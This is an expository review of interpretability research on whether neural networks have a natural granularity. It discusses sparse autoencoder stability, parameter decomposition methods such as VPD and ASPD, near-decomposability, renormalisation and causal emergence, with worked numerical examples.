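The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of the plane. Its unstable latents occupy an effective 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would already contain about 59% of the squared length of an average vector. The result also doesn't show which small groups of latents belong together, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

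Another reason to treat the plane as the unit is that it has two dimensions at any precision, while the number of latents can depend on the precision the analyst wants. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a curved concept. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, or many latents can each cover one stretch of it. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if only one latent can be active at a time, the number needed to cover a stretch of a circle grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the largest error allowed.

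Their own method learns subspaces instead of single directions. On GPT-2 it reduced feature absorption, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The main cause of unstable latents doesn't seem to be that one run splits a latent that another keeps whole. Li also replaced each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents from the other run. In the setting where 304 of 2,560 pairs had passed, this raised the number only to 345. A fixed combination would fail for the months too, because the latents in the two runs differ in both direction and activation. Li's result is therefore compatible with a shared plane, but testing this directly would require ablating whole groups of latents.

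### Whether the most stable setting is the right one

If a network had a preferred granularity, SAE training runs might agree most when their settings matched it. Lim and colleagues varied the number of active latents in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, with three seeds per setting. Each SAE had 8,192 latents and trained on a billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs, and as live if it was active at least 100 times in a test set of 1.3 million tokens.

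| Active latents per token | Live latents | Stable latents, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The best predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When one stable and one unstable latent were picked at random, the stable one had the more crowded neighbourhood about 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions.

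Latents crowded into the same subspace could produce false matches. If six latents were evenly spaced around the plane of months, any direction in that plane would have a similarity of at least 0.87 to one of them. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. At 64 and 128 active latents, the median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So most of the stable latents seem to be real counterparts rather than arbitrary directions in a shared subspace.

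The drop in stability at 256 active latents is harder to attribute to sparsity alone because the SAE also left most of its dictionary unused at that setting. Only about 1,750 latents were live, compared with about 8,000 at 64 active latents. Dead latents don't explain the whole drop, since only about 16% of the live ones were stable at 256. Recalibrating the threshold for each setting didn't remove the gap either.

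Features can also look unstable because training is incomplete. At 64 and 128 active latents, the stable share was low early in training and then rose steeply. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. As the smaller training set grew from 5 million to 50 million activations, the share of latents matching that SAE rose from 2.2% to 29%, although reconstruction was close to that SAE's from early on. But longer training may not remove all instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

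Gerasimov and colleagues also varied dictionary size, keeping 64 latents active. The table gives the share of stable latents in six of their nine cases:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
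| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

No dictionary size is the most stable throughout, even within one model. A larger dictionary can also find more repeatable latents even when they make up a smaller share of its total. In layer 10 of GPT-2, going from the smallest dictionary to the largest raises the number of stable latents from about 7,900 to 28,400 but lowers their share from 48% to 43%, so the best size there depends on whether an analyst wants to maximise the number or the share.

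Even a granularity that is clearly the most stable could be wrong, since clusterings with the wrong number of clusters can be perfectly stable. SAEs can also learn the same wrong features on every successful run, as the earlier example of nine coloured shapes shows. Suppose a TopK SAE has nine latents, one active at a time, and no constant term in its decoder. Only a dictionary with one latent per combination of colour and shape reconstructs every input perfectly, so every successful run learns that dictionary, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

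A dictionary with six latents, two active at a time, can also reconstruct the data perfectly by giving each of the three colours and three shapes its own latent. Infinitely many other dictionaries of that size do equally well, because adding the same vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every colour-shape sum unchanged. Training runs can therefore find different directions for "blue" even when the dictionary has the right number of parts, and complete agreement between runs is possible with the wrong number.

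Agreement between runs also tends to rise as the parts become coarser. *Beyond SAEs* grouped SAE latents with similar directions and compared the groups' centres between runs. On a scale where 1 means as much agreement as regrouping the same dictionary would give, the score was 0.88 for groups of about three latents, 0.94 for 12, 0.96 for 48 and 1 for 192. This supports using groups when single latents are unreliable, but the steady rise doesn't single out any group size.

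A peak in agreement at an intermediate setting would be better evidence. Song and colleagues recommend looking for such a peak when choosing the number of active latents, because too many or too few reduced agreement in their artificial data. The size of the dictionary had a similar effect. Two runs had an average similarity of about 0.97 when the dictionary had as many latents as there were true features, 0.77 when it had twice as many, and 0.60 when it had a tenth as many. Those tests assume that every feature is a single direction, so they don't cover cases like the ring of months. Lim and colleagues found only a decline in agreement from 64 active latents upwards, so the best setting could be below the range they tested.

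## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders divide a network's activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights into pieces that add up to the original network, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. The latest version of the method gives the strongest evidence so far that a network has a natural granularity, because it uses about the same number of pieces when researchers allow it eight times as many. However, runs with different seeds find different pieces, and the size of the pieces also depends on settings that this test kept fixed.

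### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ and turns x into

(v · x) u.

It takes the dot product of x and v and multiplies u by the result. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), it turns (3, 5) into (0, 6).

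A matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies a vector's horizontal part and a piece that copies its vertical part. It is also the sum of two pieces that copy the vector's parts along the two diagonals. Researchers therefore need further criteria to choose a division.

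Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three, based on applying the description-length principle to what the network does on each input:

- *Faithfulness*: the pieces add up to the network's weights.
- *Minimality*: each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- *Simplicity*: each piece has a low rank and involves few layers.

They give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one piece, and removing that piece should not change the network's output on texts that don't use the fact.

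Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) split a network's weights into pieces, estimated how much each piece influenced the output, and trained the k most influential pieces to reproduce that output without the others. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But every piece took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of k.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, divides each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. SPD also replaces the fixed k with a learned estimate of which subcomponents are necessary for each input. Its first tests were again on toy networks, and *Decomposition of Small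 Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers.

### How VPD tests whether a piece is needed

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a stricter version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices at once. The method works as follows:

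1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, which training pushes towards zero.
2. Train a second network to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent at each token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not affect the output, and 1 means that the output depends on it.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1.
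4. Choose the values of r in two ways, at random and by searching for the values that change the output most. The second way is adversarial ablation.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and importances to keep the output close to the original, as measured by the KL divergence, while penalising high importances.

SPD used only random values of r. The adversarial search matters because random values can miss the rare combinations of ablations that do the most damage.

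Testing combinations also catches subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests removing all the subcomponents it marks as unimportant together could include both. VPD also tests removing just one of them, which changes the score by 3, so both have to count as important.

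In the main decomposition, the model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.94. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents reproduce much of its behaviour but far from all of it.

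Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One in the second layer's attention block responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

### Why a lookup table fails the test

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to show why it should be possible to remove unimportant pieces in any combination. For every training input x, a researcher invents weights θₓ that give the right output on x. Each θₓ has importance 1 on its own input and 0 on all the others. One extra piece, with importance 0 everywhere, makes up the difference between the sum of the θₓ and the network's real weights.

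This division is faithful, and each input needs only one piece, since removing all the others leaves the output unchanged. But the result is only a table of memorised answers, which the researcher could construct without looking inside the network.

The table usually fails when only some of the unimportant pieces are removed. On input x₁, θ₂ has importance 0, so the output should be the same whether θ₂ is present or not. But the researcher chose θ₁ to work alone, so θ₁ + θ₂ will usually give a different output. In a division that passes the test, the pieces needed for x₁ and the pieces needed for x₂ can be present together without changing either output. This lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network.

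The same requirement prevents feature splitting. In the earlier example of the twelve months on a circle, suppose a mechanism copies the circle's plane unchanged. Two rank-one pieces, one for each axis, can do this, but most months require both. With twelve narrower pieces, each copying the direction of one month, each input requires only one. A penalty on importance alone would therefore favour the twelve pieces.

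The twelve pieces add up to six times the identity matrix, so a remainder has to subtract five times the identity. The table shows what happens to the vector for January:

| Pieces present | Output for January |
|---|---|
| All twelve and the remainder | Correct |
| January's piece only | Correct |
| January's and February's pieces | 1.8 times too long, 14 degrees off |
| All twelve without the remainder | Six times too long |

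The division into twelve pieces passes a test that keeps either everything or only the important piece. VPD also tests the other combinations, so it penalises this division heavily. The two-piece division passes VPD's test because both pieces are important for most months, so they stay at full strength.

### Eight times the capacity, the same number of pieces

If VPD doesn't split pieces, giving it more subcomponents should make little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number available from 19,456 to 155,648, or from half to four times the 38,912 in their main decomposition. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, so the extra capacity went unused. The number needed per token and the accuracy of the output also stayed about the same.

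They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Both kinds used nearly all their latents, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

The model's four layers also used very different numbers of subcomponents, although each had 9,728 available. They used 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472, counting only subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million. If the method tended to fill a fixed share of its capacity, these numbers would be more alike.

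This is better evidence for a natural granularity than anything from SAEs of different sizes, where the analyst largely chooses the number of latents. The evidence comes mainly from one small language model, but Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other network they decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

The exact number is less certain than its stability. The four layers above add up to 9,972 subcomponents, well over 7,000, because that count uses a different threshold for which subcomponents are in use. The pieces themselves can also change while their number stays constant, as the ring of cliques showed.

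To check for splitting directly, Bushnaq and colleagues matched pieces between small and large decompositions by the similarity of their output directions. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that many had split. For VPD, the figure was only 2.7%. But subcomponents from different VPD runs were generally not very similar, so few could have had two matches even if splitting was common. The low match rate is therefore less convincing evidence against splitting than the constant count.

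Another experiment suggests that VPD's pieces reflect the network's own computation more closely than transcoders do. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output, then replaced all four MLPs with them. Among the transcoders trained on clean inputs, meaning the original model's activations, the best raised the loss by only 0.18 when tested on clean inputs. When each layer instead received the errors of earlier layers, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case, so it was less accurate than the best transcoder on clean inputs but depended much less on having them.

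### Different pieces from different seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained five VPD decompositions that differed only in their seed. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another run, and then averaged these similarities:

| Pieces compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
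| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

Before training, the similarity was about 0.13 for VPD's read and write directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the runs do learn something in common. The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If both directions have a similarity of 0.7, for example, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.49. But even the separate directions are much less similar across runs than those of the best transcoders.

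The runs might find the same mechanisms but divide them differently, as with the two pairs of pieces that add up to the identity matrix. A horizontal piece from one pair and a diagonal piece from the other have a similarity of 0.5, although the pairs have identical sums. If this were the main cause of the low agreement between runs, grouping subcomponents into components should raise the agreement a lot. Grouping raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32, though better groupings might do more.

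The tests of persistence and recurrence thus favor different methods. VPD uses a stable number of pieces but finds different ones each time, while the transcoders with the highest agreement were of a type that splits its latents when the dictionary grows.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds. They suspect that a network has many equally good decompositions, because neural networks can implement the same behaviour in many ways. In that case, the good decompositions of a network could all have the same number of pieces but differ in what the pieces are. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix needs two rank-one pieces, but many different pairs will do. The experiments are compatible with this, but they don't rule out that VPD often finds poor decompositions that happen to have similar numbers of pieces.

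### What still depends on the method

VPD requires each subcomponent to have rank one and belong to a single matrix, whatever the network's structure. A mechanism that rotates a plane has rank two, so VPD needs at least two subcomponents to represent it. The 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents could therefore make up a much smaller number of mechanisms.

In an attention block, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token takes information from. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to the most recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The natural unit here seems to be the pair, which is in one sense smaller than an attention head but works across several heads.

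Rank-one pieces can also be too coarse, because two unrelated mechanisms sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix. The basic penalty on importance does not favor separating them. If each mechanism is important on 250 tokens in a batch, with no overlap, the penalty is 500 whether or not they share a subcomponent.

VPD therefore adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. If it is important on s tokens in a batch, and its importance is always 0 or 1, this penalty is proportional to

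s log₂(1 + s).

A shared subcomponent with s = 500 has a penalty of about 4,484, and two separate ones, each with s = 250, have a combined penalty of about 3,986. Separating the mechanisms now lowers the total penalty by about 11%.

The weight of this penalty is another granularity setting. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too low a weight tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The penalty on importance also needs tuning, because too high a value ruins the reconstruction and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once. In the capacity test, the number of pieces is stable when only the number available changes. A stronger test would also vary the penalties and look for a range over which the same pieces remain.

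SPD had seemed to split subcomponents when the penalty on importance was high, an earlier sign of sensitivity that the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes to a mathematical bug. Below the post, a reader pointed out that VPD depends on different tokens needing different pieces. The reply conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token.

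### How robust the pieces are

The argument against feature splitting assumes that removing unimportant pieces in any combination leaves the output unchanged. VPD achieves this only in part. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversarial search more steps to find a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 at 20 steps to 1.35 at 40, 3.84 at 80, 25 at 160 and 40 at 320. For comparison, the threshold for necessity in Shilov and colleagues' tests was 0.7.

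*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore describes the requirement as "only partially satisfied". Some low-importance pieces must affect the output in certain combinations, so VPD could still contain some spurious pieces. The constant count makes widespread splitting unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every piece is genuine.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the method could be much more robust, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, pieces that an input doesn't need still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 such pieces each raise or lower an output by 0.01 at random. Their combined effect is typically about 0.3, because most of the noise cancels. A search that keeps only the pieces that raise the output can change it by about 5.

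To limit this, in their evaluations they make the search use the same combination of ablations on every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise on a single text. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations that researchers want to perform. This is reasonable for editing or studying a model, but it means that whether a division is acceptable depends partly on its intended use.

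### Grouping subcomponents into components

Because many mechanisms need several subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to group them by description length. Whenever a component is important, its cost is

log₂ k + αr,

where k is the number of components and r is the component's rank. The first term is the cost of saying which component it is. The second stands for the cost of describing the component's contents, and the analyst chooses its weight, α. A higher α gives smaller components.

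Suppose two rank-one components are each important on s tokens, and when one is important, the other is too with probability c. Kept separate, they cost

2s(log₂ k + α).

A merged component has rank two and is important whenever either part is, which happens on 2s − cs tokens. Its cost is therefore

(2 − c)s(log₂ k + 2α),

if k is large enough that losing one component hardly changes log₂ k. Merging saves cs log₂ k on names but adds 2(1 − c)sα for contents, because the description now includes both parts even when only one is important. The merged component is cheaper when

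α < [c/(1 − c)] · log₂(k)/2.

With 7,000 components, the pair merges when c is above 0.14 if α is 1, and above 0.76 if α is 20. The analyst's choice of α can therefore determine whether the same subcomponents form large, loose components or small, tight ones.

The rule also depends on the size of the whole dictionary:

| Number of components (k) | Lowest c for merging, α = 1 | Lowest c for merging, α = 20 |
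|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 7,000 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 70,000 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

At α = 20, a pair with c = 0.72 stays separate among 7,000 components but merges among 70,000, even if the pair itself is unchanged. This resembles the resolution limit of modularity, but the effect is much weaker because the threshold depends on the logarithm of k.

The rule is approximate because, with one component fewer, each of the others also takes slightly fewer bits to name. For a pair that is important about as often as the average component, accounting for this lowers the thresholds for k = 7,000 to about 0.04 at α = 1 and 0.73 at α = 20. The approximation is therefore good at high α, but at low α it is good only for pairs that are important much more often than average.

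The value of α also affects whether a specialised piece stays separate from a general one. Suppose the specialised piece is important only on tokens where the general one is, and on a share q of those tokens. Under the same approximation, merging is favoured when q is above α/(α + log₂ k). For k = 7,000, that threshold is about 7% at α = 1 and 61% at α = 20. A low α would therefore hide many specialised pieces inside general ones.

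Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Their grouping method considers only whether subcomponents are important at the same token, so it could miss a mechanism whose subcomponents act at different tokens, such as the query and key subcomponents of an induction head.

### One decomposition at several resolutions

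Bushnaq and colleagues propose making one decomposition readable at several levels of detail instead of searching for a single right one. VPD currently tries to sort subcomponents into important and unimportant ones for each token, although their effects on the output vary continuously. A future version could instead predict how accurate a description can be before it has to include each subcomponent. A rough description of how the model processes a text would then list only the few most influential subcomponents, and more accurate descriptions would add the rest in order of influence.

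The existing importances allow a crude version of this. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 gives a loss of 3.02, compared with 2.94 for keeping all those above 0. But the importances weren't trained for this use. The proposal also changes only how many pieces a description includes. Each piece would still have rank one, so an analyst who wanted coarser pieces would have to group them.

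### Results on larger models

It is not yet clear whether VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. It then tested whether a language model could pick out the odd text among five, four of which activated the same subcomponent. The language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing. The subcomponents in Gemma also overlapped heavily in the words that activated them.

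Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so the activations are needed to help choose among them. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse code for the activations, much like an SAE, and links each entry to a rank-one piece of the weights. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of relying on the model's final output. In the same test, the language model was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

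ASPD's pieces were also better for editing than VPD's. When Cao and colleagues removed the ASPD pieces of Qwen's matrix that most affected a chosen feature, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

These results count against VPD as a ready-made tool for large models, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could work. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty on importance for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues say it usually needs tuning for each one. But Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they let the penalty adjust itself during training. They also decomposed one matrix at a time in these tests, whereas the original experiment decomposed all 24 together.

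ASPD lacks the features of VPD that support a natural granularity. The analyst sets both the number of pieces and the average number active per token. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. They did so because adding these requirements to related methods had mixed or negative effects. Without them, ASPD has no comparable protection against splitting, so its clearer pieces are not evidence that the number of pieces is a property of the network.

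Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, dividing each into 6,144 pieces, for a total of 442,368. Some pieces were still broader than they expected. For example, they found a piece in an induction head for tokens that follow any name, but none for tokens that follow "John" in particular. They suggest that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

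## When a coarser description can stand on its own

A coarse description of a network can stand on its own if its large parts are enough to predict one another's behaviour to within a known error. Physicists call this condition separation of scales, where a scale is a level of detail. The condition is easy to check in simple systems, but checking it in large neural networks is still mostly a research goal. Researchers can directly test whether a high-level algorithm describes a network, but incompatible algorithms can pass the same test.

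### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises his example of heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through aggregates such as their average temperature.

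Four cubicles are enough to show how this works. Cubicles 1 and 2 form one pair, and 3 and 4 form another. Heat flows at rate 1 between the two members of a pair, and at rate ε between any two cubicles in different pairs. The temperatures x then change according to

dx/dt = −Lx,

where L is the graph's Laplacian. This is a matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the link weights everywhere else, so the row for cubicle 1 is (1 + 2ε, −1, −ε, −ε). Each eigenvector of L is a pattern of temperatures that keeps its shape as it fades, and its eigenvalue is the rate of fading:

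| Pattern | Eigenvalue | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pair warmer than the other | 4ε | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Difference inside the first pair | 2 + 2ε | 2.02 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Difference inside the second pair | 2 + 2ε | 2.02 | 2.2 | 4 |

At ε = 0.01, differences inside a pair fade about fifty times as fast as the difference between the pairs. Suppose the cubicles start at 20, 10, 8 and 2 degrees. After two units of time, the ten-degree difference inside the first pair has shrunk to about 0.2 degrees, while the ten-degree difference between the pairs' averages is still 9.2. From then on, the two averages describe the building's temperatures almost perfectly, so the pairs are real units. At ε = 1, all differences fade at the same rate, so there is no more reason to group cubicle 1 with cubicle 2 than with cubicle 3.

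Between these extremes the ratio of the two rates is (1 + ε)/2ε, which falls smoothly as ε grows, so someone still has to judge how large a gap is enough. But the ratio is a property of the graph and does not depend on the units of time. The random walks of Markov Stability use the same gap. Several large gaps in a graph's eigenvalues suggest several nested levels, and a steady rise without gaps suggests a continuum.

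A coarse description needs more than an equation of its own, because its variables can follow one exactly and still reveal almost nothing about the system. If X and Y are the average temperatures of the two pairs, then dX/dt = −2ε(X − Y), which doesn't involve the temperatures of individual cubicles. But the wrong grouping, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, also gives such an equation, with 1 + ε in place of 2ε. In the example, both averages from the wrong grouping are close to 10 degrees after two units of time, although every cubicle is near either 14.6 or 5.4.

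*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore requires the coarse variables both to reproduce the system's coarse behaviour and to determine the fine states accurately enough to replace them. The correct pairs meet both requirements when ε is small, while the wrong pairs meet only the first.

Neural networks are harder to divide than buildings because they are nonlinear. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that nonlinearity is a problem for near-decomposability, since small differences can grow into large ones. For example, a weak signal from a distant group may switch on a neuron that was just below its threshold, and later weights may amplify the result. A gap in the eigenvalues of a graph of neurons is therefore a reason to suspect that the graph's communities are real units, but researchers still have to test them by intervening.

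### Renormalisation

Renormalisation is physicists' general framework for working out which details they can ignore at a given scale. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting it to neural networks. In each step, coarse-graining replaces many fine variables with fewer coarse ones, for instance by averaging them. Rescaling then changes the units so that the new description is comparable with the old one. Quantities that grow over many steps are called *relevant*, and those that shrink are called *irrelevant*.

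A long list of independent random numbers might have a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 and a skewness of 2 (skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is). We can replace each neighbouring pair with its average, then multiply by √2 to bring the standard deviation back to 1. Each such step multiplies the mean by √2 and divides the skewness by √2. After ten steps, each number combines 1,024 of the original ones, the mean is 3.2 and the skewness is about 0.06. The mean is relevant, and anyone working with the coarse numbers can ignore the skewness. The skewness would still matter to someone predicting the largest number in the original list, so relevance depends on what one is trying to predict.

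It is less obvious what to average over in a neural network than in a crystal, because neurons do not have neighbours in the sense that atoms do. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish scales implicit in the model from scales that a tool imposes. Their clearest example of an implicit scale is the noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. Overall composition appears at high noise levels, and textures and edges appear later. Language models have several candidate scales. One is the length of text over which a property stays the same, since topic and tone last for long stretches while grammatical details change from word to word.

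Explicit scales include the number of clusters and the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues argue that an explicit scale should match an implicit one, so that the finest parts a tool returns correspond to the finest structure the network has learned. They also warn that a setting such as dictionary size is probably not a scale in the physicists' sense. This warning fits the evidence that the sparsity penalty causes sparse autoencoders to split latents.

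They do not expect a "single, canonical" implicit scheme, since different theories can describe the same network at different scales. This is some evidence against one natural granularity, but not conclusive, because different schemes may still agree at large scales. In physics, many different ways of coarse-graining lead to the same large-scale theory. If the same happened in neural networks, researchers could start from different schemes and still agree on the coarse parts.

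The aim of the proposal is a guarantee. Let h be a network's internal state, X(h) some behaviour that matters, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and δ any change confined to the variables that the coarse description leaves out. Separation of scales would then mean that

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ η

for a known small η. The bound has to cover the worst δ, including rare ones. An average would not be enough, because a detail can shrink under coarse-graining and still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Physicists call such details dangerously irrelevant.

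Physicists can prove separation of scales for many idealised systems. Neural network theory has exact results in certain limits where layers become infinitely wide, and researchers have observed gaps in some spectra of real networks that resemble the gap in the four-cubicle example. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model for studying how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real models, but they leave both for future work. They expect rigorous guarantees to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and acknowledge that some of the physics may not carry over at all.

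### How precise an interpretation has to be

Vaintrob, who co-wrote that proposal, had earlier argued in *Dmitry's Koan* that a network can be interpreted only at a given precision. He starts from two absurd extremes. Counts of three- and four-word sequences can account for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained language model and a large Llama model, yet nobody would say that these counts explain Llama. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to cover every accident of the training data and the random starting weights.

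The first extreme looks better than it should because loss is logarithmic. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10.8, word-sequence counts give 4.8 and the full model gives 2.8. The counts then explain 75% of the improvement. But the remaining difference of 2 means that the full model typically gives the correct next word about seven times the probability that the counts do (e² ≈ 7.4). Most of what makes the model useful could therefore be in the last 25% of the improvement.

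Vaintrob objects that the obvious compromise of explaining everything that helps the network perform well includes too much, since a network with spare capacity can lower its training loss by memorising single examples. Counting only what improves performance on new data is better, but it still doesn't give a clear cut-off. For example, a network may memorise a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen web pages repeat. The quotation is likely to appear in new data too, so memorising it technically counts as generalising. Mechanisms range from this kind to very general ones, and an interpretation has to stop somewhere along that range.

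Vaintrob suggests making the stopping point explicit by "natural degradation". A researcher picks a loss somewhat higher than the trained network's, then uses a noisy version of gradient descent to sample weights that give this loss and are close to the trained ones. He expects this to remove mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify but improve the loss only a little, such as memorised quotations. The researcher can then check which findings about the original network still hold for the degraded one.

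Vaintrob's proposal has not been tested experimentally, and he doubts that loss is always the best measure of precision. But it does suggest a way to test his view. Even if every interpretation has a precision, some precisions may be more natural than others. The network would have levels if mechanisms disappeared in distinct waves as the loss got worse, and a continuum if they disappeared one by one at a steady rate.

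### Choosing the level with the most causal power

Separation of scales asks whether a coarse description is good enough. The theory of causal emergence makes the stronger claim that a coarse description can be better than the fine one, and it offers a rule for choosing a level. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures the causal power of a description by its effective information. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much the starting state reveals about the next one:

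EI = H(next) − H(next | start).

The first term is the entropy of the next state in bits, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the starting state is known. The best level is the one with the highest EI.

Consider a system with four states. It moves at random among the first three but never leaves the fourth. When all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which gives H(next) = 2 bits. Knowing the starting state still leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four, and none in the other, so H(next | start) is about 1.19 bits. Effective information (EI) is the difference, about 0.81 bits. Now merge the first three states into one. The coarse system always stays in the state it starts in, so its EI is 1 bit. By this measure the coarse description has more causal power, because it leaves out distinctions that make no difference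 to what happens next.

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain is only a "normalization issue", because the two calculations use different distributions of interventions. Setting the four fine states equally often puts the system in the merged state three quarters of the time, while the coarse calculation puts it there half the time. The gain disappears if both levels use the same distribution:

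| How often one sets each fine state | Information, fine level | Information, coarse level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 for each of the first three, 1/2 for the fourth | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Effective information compares the fine level in the first row with the coarse level in the second. When the distributions match, the coarse level can never score higher, because the fine state determines the coarse one.

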